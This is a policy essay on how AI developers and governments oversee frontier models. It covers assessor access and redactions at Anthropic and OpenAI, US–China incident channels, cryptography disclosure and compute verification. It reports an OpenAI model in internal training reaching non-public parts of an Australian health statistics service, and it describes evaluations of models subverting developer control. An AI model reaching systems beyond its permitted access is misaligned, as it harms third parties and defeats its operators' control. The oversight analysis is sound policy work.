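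METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions, which a deferential assessor would probably not have done. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

According to METR's November report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, which began in August. Anthropic's October terms allow fewer redactions. According to Сизов, Anthropic cannot veto a report and can redact only material in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged advice and model architecture. METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The next report will show whether the narrower categories give readers more evidence.

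#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive, though they improve on its earlier ones. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

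In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, although contract work can still make a model safer.

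The other two assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published enough about their terms to compare them with METR's at Anthropic. The details come from METR and Bot Mutiny, from Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz, and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic (November report) | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
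|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | How far AI speeds up research | Whether models subvert their developers' control | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
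| What the assessor can still disclose | That redactions took place and whether findings depend on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | Refused requests for access, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and internal use is the danger that government reviews are most likely to miss. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but the public would not know which findings it had ignored.

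Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it gives OpenAI some control over whether employees' damaging statements about it are published. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like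 access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

Both companies chose their assessors and can stop inviting them. A law could fix this by letting a regulator appoint assessors and guaranteeing their access. Even so, METR has the right to describe what its host removed, and the US government has given no outsider the same right over its own review of models. The public knows more about the limits on METR's work at Anthropic than about the August framework.

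### Who may see the evidence

A foreign legislature has already run into those limits. On 27 November, the business committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

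Byrne has the better argument, provided the committee can keep the copy secure. The exchange also shows a limit on states' power to compel disclosure, which is much weaker over developers based abroad. Britain's Parliament can do little to make a company in San Francisco hand over its research data, though the company would find a US subpoena harder to refuse. Countries that rely on foreign models may therefore need to require access to such evidence in large public contracts.

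Nationality rules could also exclude assessors. Transluce's terms let OpenAI screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest but include no nationality rule, though a new export order could quickly add one. Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for foreign employees of Anthropic and of listed organizations, so a foreign METR researcher would still have needed a licence unless METR was on the list.

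Secrecy rules may exclude more people than export rules do. The United States normally grants security clearances only to its citizens, so most foreign researchers could not examine the classified hacking benchmark, however well qualified. AISI could perhaps see it under an intelligence-sharing arrangement between the two governments, but a Canadian academic probably could not. Checking staff individually would protect secrets and exclude far fewer good testers.

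A model's country of origin matters least when its weights are open. American and British officials tested Kimi K3 without the Chinese government's permission. But they could not see its training records or how Moonshot AI's staff use its unreleased models, and there is no known Chinese equivalent of METR's access at Anthropic.

### Remedies

Governments could keep the power to stop a dangerous model and still make officials answer for using it. Six remedies address different problems.

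| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Favouritism and surprise | Developers may train to the test |
| Written reasons | Careless or hidden decisions | Officials can write something vague |
| Time limits | Delay as a form of pressure | Officials can issue a new order |
| Appeal | Mistaken or unlawful orders | Courts are slow and often defer on national security |
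| Reports to the legislature | Long-term abuse | Members may lack time, expertise or interest |
| Cleared independent reviewers | Errors in secret evidence | Governments can choose or dismiss them |

Published criteria would help developers most, because they could plan before a release instead of negotiating after one. Officials can manage the risk that companies will train to the test by publishing what a model must not be able to do and the score that triggers a review, but keeping the individual questions secret, as schools do with exams.

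Requiring officials to give written reasons for their orders is the easiest remedy, and several others depend on it. Without written reasons, a judge has little to review, and a legislative committee can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike. In June, one page would have been enough to describe the type of fault in Fable 5, the harm officials feared, why a narrower order would not work, and what Anthropic had to do to end the controls.

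Orders should have both a time limit and a right of appeal, because a court may rule on an appeal long after officials have lifted the order. If a suspension lapsed unless a judge renewed it, the developer would not have to sue. Judges may still defer to officials, but they would at least see evidence that the government did not publish in June.

Reports to a legislature work more slowly, but they can show patterns that a single case can't, such as whether officials usually clear American companies faster than foreign ones, or companies that support the government faster than those that criticize it. An annual count of reviews, delays, suspensions and reversals would reveal no secrets. Byrne's committee would still need cooperation from a developer or its home government to examine the cases behind those figures when they involve a foreign model.

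People with security clearance should review secret evidence. Britain has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer with access to secret material who publishes reports on how the government uses its powers. A similar reviewer for AI could read the classified benchmark, compare officials' decisions with the benchmark's scores, and publish a conclusion. A useful extra rule, based on METR's terms, is that the reviewer should be free to say what kinds of evidence the government removed from the report and whether the conclusion depended on them.

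Such a reviewer also needs protection from the officials under review. Members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had security clearances and examined secret surveillance programmes, but in January 2025 President Trump removed three of them, leaving the board without a quorum. A reviewer of AI decisions would need a fixed term, a budget that ministers cannot cut in retaliation, and a legal right to publish. Trump's planned ten-person safety board would be a good start if Congress gave it those protections.

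## International oversight when states control their own models

In June 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing internal training and evaluation got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australian officials could secure their own server but had no practical way to inspect the model or stop the exercise. The American pre-release review would not have helped either, because OpenAI was not about to release the model.

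A model can cause harm across borders within seconds, but a state can inspect and stop only the models it controls. Its safety therefore depends partly on the information and commitments other states are willing to give.

### What governments already share

Nine countries and the European Union set up a network of government AI institutes in November 2024, with Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States among the members. In their first joint test, American, British and Singaporean testers put the same questions to Meta's Llama 3.1, as much to compare their methods as to judge the model. Later exercises tested models in ten languages and looked at AI agents.

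This work is useful because testers who get different results from the same model cannot check each other. But the first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so no developer had to agree to the testing. Members are not required to share what they find about a closed model, and a company can leave out a foreign institute, as Anthropic did to Britain's AISI with Mythos 5.1.

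AI summits have produced promises rather than tests. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier models could cause serious harm. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a level they had set themselves. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only company from mainland China among them. It had still not published a framework by mid-2026, and nobody had the power to penalize it.

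Of the international bodies involved, the United Nations has the widest membership but the least contact with actual models. In 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI, and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarize existing research each year. The panel cannot demand a developer's unpublished results. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

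| | Information shared | Binding? | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government institutes | Test methods and some results | No | China and most developing countries |
| Company pledges from Seoul | Published safety frameworks | No | Companies that did not sign, such as DeepSeek |
| UN panel and dialogue | Summaries of research, governments' views | No | No country, but military AI is outside the remit |
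| US–China dialogue and channel | Views on risks; alerts about serious incidents, once the channel works | No published duty | Every other country, and the developers |

Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If China and these countries start testing models together, there could be two groups of testers that do not see each other's results.

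### The US–China dialogue and its incident channel

The United States and China make nearly all the strongest models, so an agreement between them would matter more than any wider arrangement. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

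Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced an agreement on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and on a communication channel for incidents, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an almost identical Chinese statement, which uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

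Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what notice each side would give the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) that the governments had set no start date for the channel and had still not said publicly who would staff it, what would count as reportable, or what either side should do after an alert.

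Experts disagree about how much the channel could do. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who argues that the channel requires only that both countries admit they are vulnerable, not that they trust each other. His argument seems right, though incomplete. A government that found a strange program in its power grid would want to know quickly whether it was an attack or someone's runaway agent, especially if a rival might be responsible.

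A communication channel between governments is useless if nobody answers. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before they face an AI crisis. Regular test messages between crises would be an easy way to form that habit.

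The treaty on nuclear accidents that governments wrote in the five months after Chernobyl may be a better model than the Cold War hotline. It requires each member to notify the countries that could be affected. It covers releases that cross a border and could matter for another state's safety, and it lists the facts to send, such as the time, place and likely cause. An AI version could require notice within a day when a model acts outside its operator's control against a system in another country. OpenAI's intrusion in Australia would probably have met that test, but under the present arrangement Australia would not have been entitled to notice. Bessent wants transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

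The dialogue may prove more useful than the channel. Bessent said in November that the two governments planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, though China's public summary did not mention this. China's required tests barely cover hacking or biological weapons, so even a list of what American testers look for could improve them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only "major" operations, and the narrower version would exclude a drone choosing a single target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military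 AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. People outside a command centre could not easily check whether it was being followed.

Both governments have kept tightening their controls while they talk. Beijing proposed its limits on exporting AI models three weeks after the September agreement (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*), and Washington tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The White House also wants the talks to stay small. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

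### The December cryptography disclosure

A case from this month shows how AI companies now disclose a dangerous discovery. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and the statement did not name the algorithms or describe the methods, which they are withholding. The companies say they see no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

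The rest of the world learned of the discovery in stages. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported. There is no public sign that anyone warned China, or most other countries, before the announcement.

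Much of this went well. The companies reported even though they had no obvious legal duty to. A second government vouched for the finding without revealing the method, which gave the public more assurance than it got about Fable 5 in June. Secrecy also harms foreigners less than usual here, because the remedy is public. A bank in Jakarta can adopt the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, though it can't tell which of its systems to fix first.

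Withholding the methods is clearly justified for now, but it may not work for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others probably can too. Open-weight models trail the best public closed ones by a few months. The lag behind unreleased models is longer, but could still be shorter than the time banks and hospitals worldwide need to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027.

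The order in which people found out also creates a conflict of interest. The National Security Agency protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it has reason both to fix a weakness at home and to keep using it abroad. Nothing suggests that the agency has kept using a weakness in this way, but a foreign government cannot rule it out. Beijing would not choose Britain as a witness, because Britain shares intelligence closely with the United States.

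Sharing the discovery would have been a good first use of the US–China channel, though it may not count as an incident, since no model misbehaved. The US government could have sent the Chinese government the text of the public statement a day early. This would have disclosed only what the companies were about to publish, and it would have shown that the two governments can use the channel to share bad news.

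### How national control could help

The case for state control as a basis for international oversight goes like this:

1. Countries need reliable promises about what developers elsewhere will not build or release.
2. A company that faces strong competitors cannot be relied on to keep such a promise by itself.
3. A state that controls the company can make it comply.
4. So agreements on frontier AI need states that control their developers.

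Countries could defend themselves instead of relying on promises. Defence works fairly well against hacking, because a system patched against a known attack stays protected from it, but much less well against an engineered virus, because no country can protect its citizens from one quickly.

Several of the developers that signed in Seoul have weakened their pledges to pause, which supports the claim about competition. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in September that stricter regulation of frontier AI would require cooperation between the United States and China. He was not neutral, since he also warned against letting China take the lead, but his argument about cooperation does not depend on which country is ahead.

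The third claim is the weakest, because a state that can make a developer comply may choose not to. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but it used its complete control over its laboratories to run a huge secret weapons programme in them. A private company would have found it much harder to hide thousands of scientists from its own government. State control also has limits. Beijing could not now keep a promise about Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the model's weights are on computers all over the world.

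A state can comply with an international agreement without owning the companies it covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to private factories, for example, and international inspectors visit those in the United States under a law the country passed to let them in. A state could likewise comply with an agreement on AI if it had the legal power to inspect developers and stop releases.

### How it could hurt

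Critics of national control make a case with three strands. They say that it multiplies developers, encourages racing, and makes inspection look like espionage.

An agreement is harder to sustain with more members, because a breach by any one of them can undermine it. Suppose each state has a 5% chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one breaks it that year is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%, with two states, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with ten. The number of pairs that have to trust each other rises from 1 to 45.

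However, very few sovereign AI projects would count towards the ten. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, and that most national projects fine-tune someone else's model. A Danish language model, for example, makes no difference to an agreement about biological weapons. The worry becomes serious only if governments follow South Korea in paying for their own frontier models, or if ordinary models become dangerous as the technology gets cheaper.

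There is better evidence that governments see AI as a race. When prominent industry figures called for a slowdown in September, Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Bessent still describes American labs' lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Pressure can also strengthen the rival it is meant to hold back. Asia Times describes a consensus in China that more American curbs will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

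States did not start this race, and companies would compete for customers without them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects firms on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage whatever the governments agree. A state could slow its own companies down, but it has little reason to do so alone, and even less if it has spent billions on a national model.

The worry about espionage is hard to answer because inspecting a model and stealing from it can look the same. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Distilling a model requires asking it questions and keeping the answers, as foreign testers also must. Testers need far fewer answers, and the two sides could agree on a limit, but a company that saw the traffic would still have to be told who sent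 it.

Inspecting a model's weights is riskier still because, unlike a nuclear reactor, they can fit on one drive that an inspector could take away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

These problems come mostly from treating a model as a national treasure, while the benefits cited for state control come from having the legal power to stop a model. At least in principle, a state can have that power without treating its models as national treasures, and such a state would be a much better treaty partner.

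### What verification would need

A state's promise to limit training or keep a dangerous model off the market is worth little unless others can check it. States would need to declare their computing sites, open their training runs to inspection, and test each other's models.

#### Declared computing sites

Large training runs need many chips in one place, so states could declare every site above some size and let inspectors count the chips. The size chosen matters because a smaller site can do the same training more slowly. An Nvidia B200 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A site with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in 13 days, so an inspector who came once a month could miss the whole run. About 3,500 chips would reach the threshold in a year. They would draw roughly 6 megawatts before cooling, little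 enough to pass for an ordinary data centre.

Inspectors could use satellites and electricity records to find giant data centers but not small ones, so they would also need sales records from chipmakers. Getting those records is practical while so few companies make advanced chips, but it will get harder as China makes more of its own.

#### Inspected training runs

After inspectors locate the chips, they need to find out how they are being used. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training and record a digital fingerprint of each copy. The developer cannot change these fingerprints later without being caught. Inspectors then pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from one copy to the next, and check that the result matches the saved copy.

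Inspectors would need to rerun only a small part of a training run to have a good chance of catching a developer's lies about it. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer lied about 50 of them. Inspectors who recheck 50 at random have about a 93% chance of finding at least one lie, using 5% of the compute that training took. This method can't detect runs at undeclared sites, so it depends on an accurate count of the chips first.

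#### Tests of each other's models

Mutual evaluation is the easiest of the three to start, since American and British testers already examine Chinese open-weight models. For closed models, each side would have to let the other's testers use its model over the internet or in a guarded room. The testers would want to record the model's fingerprint, since a government could otherwise submit a weaker version than the one it uses.

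#### The rules in the way

| Step | What inspectors need | Sovereignty rules that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Locations, chip counts, power use and visits | Secrecy about military and intelligence data centres |
| Inspected runs | Saved weights, training data and records | Export controls on weights and know-how, including China's proposed ban for models trained on sensitive national data |
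| Mutual evaluation | Use of the model, and agreed test questions | The classified American hacking benchmark; nationality rules like those in the June order |

Some of these obstacles still leave room for international oversight. China's draft rules would let foreigners use even restricted models online, so foreign testers could use them too. Inspectors could rerun training on machines inside the host country so that the weights never leave it. The United States could exempt named inspectors from an export order with a single letter, as it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from part of an order in June.

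Military sites are an obstacle to international oversight. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through "managed access", which lets a state cover equipment or close off rooms as long as it shows in some other way that it is not cheating. That could work for counting chips, but it would work badly for a training run, because the data and methods a military wants to hide are what an inspector needs to see. If governments don't solve this problem, a treaty can end up without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add them, saying that visits would endanger trade secrets and national security.

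Even willing governments could not verify a broad limit on training today, but they could verify a narrower promise, such as one that no developer will publish the weights of a model that scores above an agreed level on a shared test of biological knowledge. Anyone with an internet connection could see a breach. Neither Trump's nor Xi's position at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, though, amounts to an offer to admit inspectors. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

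### Pooled testing and pooled models

Middle powers are not part of the US–China talks and, acting alone, have little chance of inspecting either country's developers. Some want to act together by sharing testers, combining their purchases, or building models jointly.

Sharing the work of testing is the most promising idea because any country can download an open-weight model and test it without permission. The strongest open-weight model is a few months behind the frontier, so testing it also gives some indication of what closed models could do a few months earlier. One institute could specialize in hacking, another in biology and a third in local languages. They should still repeat some of each other's work, because a mistake in a test they all relied on would affect every country's results. The obvious difficulty is that countries can benefit from published results without paying for them,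 and most governments have not treated catastrophic risks as urgent.

Closed models are harder to test because the developer has to give testers access. A developer that would ignore a request from New Zealand alone might agree if twenty governments pooled their purchasing. Stanford FSI describes a possible "third stack", an alternative to the American and Chinese ecosystems built on open-source models and varied hardware. It would be viable only if a coalition agreed on common standards for buying AI. The same coalition could refuse to buy any model for public services unless its testers had examined the model and its members would be told about serious incidents.

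The members would have good reasons to act on their own. Stanford FSI expects that Washington might see a third stack as a threat and offer individual countries separate deals. The United Arab Emirates has already moved closer to the United States and will host OpenAI's first Stargate data centre abroad. Threats to withhold something valuable, such as critical minerals, may also work only once, because whoever is threatened will then look for another source.

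Washington could instead offer assured access to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments, an option discussed in the same memo. Few countries would be likely to trust that assurance, according to the memo, and this doubt is fair after June. Another problem is that the buyers would make the safety commitments, although the most dangerous models are in the seller's country. Buyers should ask for commitments in return, starting with test results and notice of incidents like the one in Australia.

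Joint models would do less for oversight at present. Chatham House cites OpenEuroLLM, a family of open models for European languages, and Singapore's SEA-LION as signs that regions can build sovereign AI together. Both are worthwhile, but neither is near the frontier, so they offer little practice in handling dangerous abilities. A frontier model built by middle powers would add another developer to the race. One shared project would still be better than ten national ones, provided the partners opened it to outside testers from the start. Otherwise they would be asking Washington and Beijing for access that they had not allowed to their own model.
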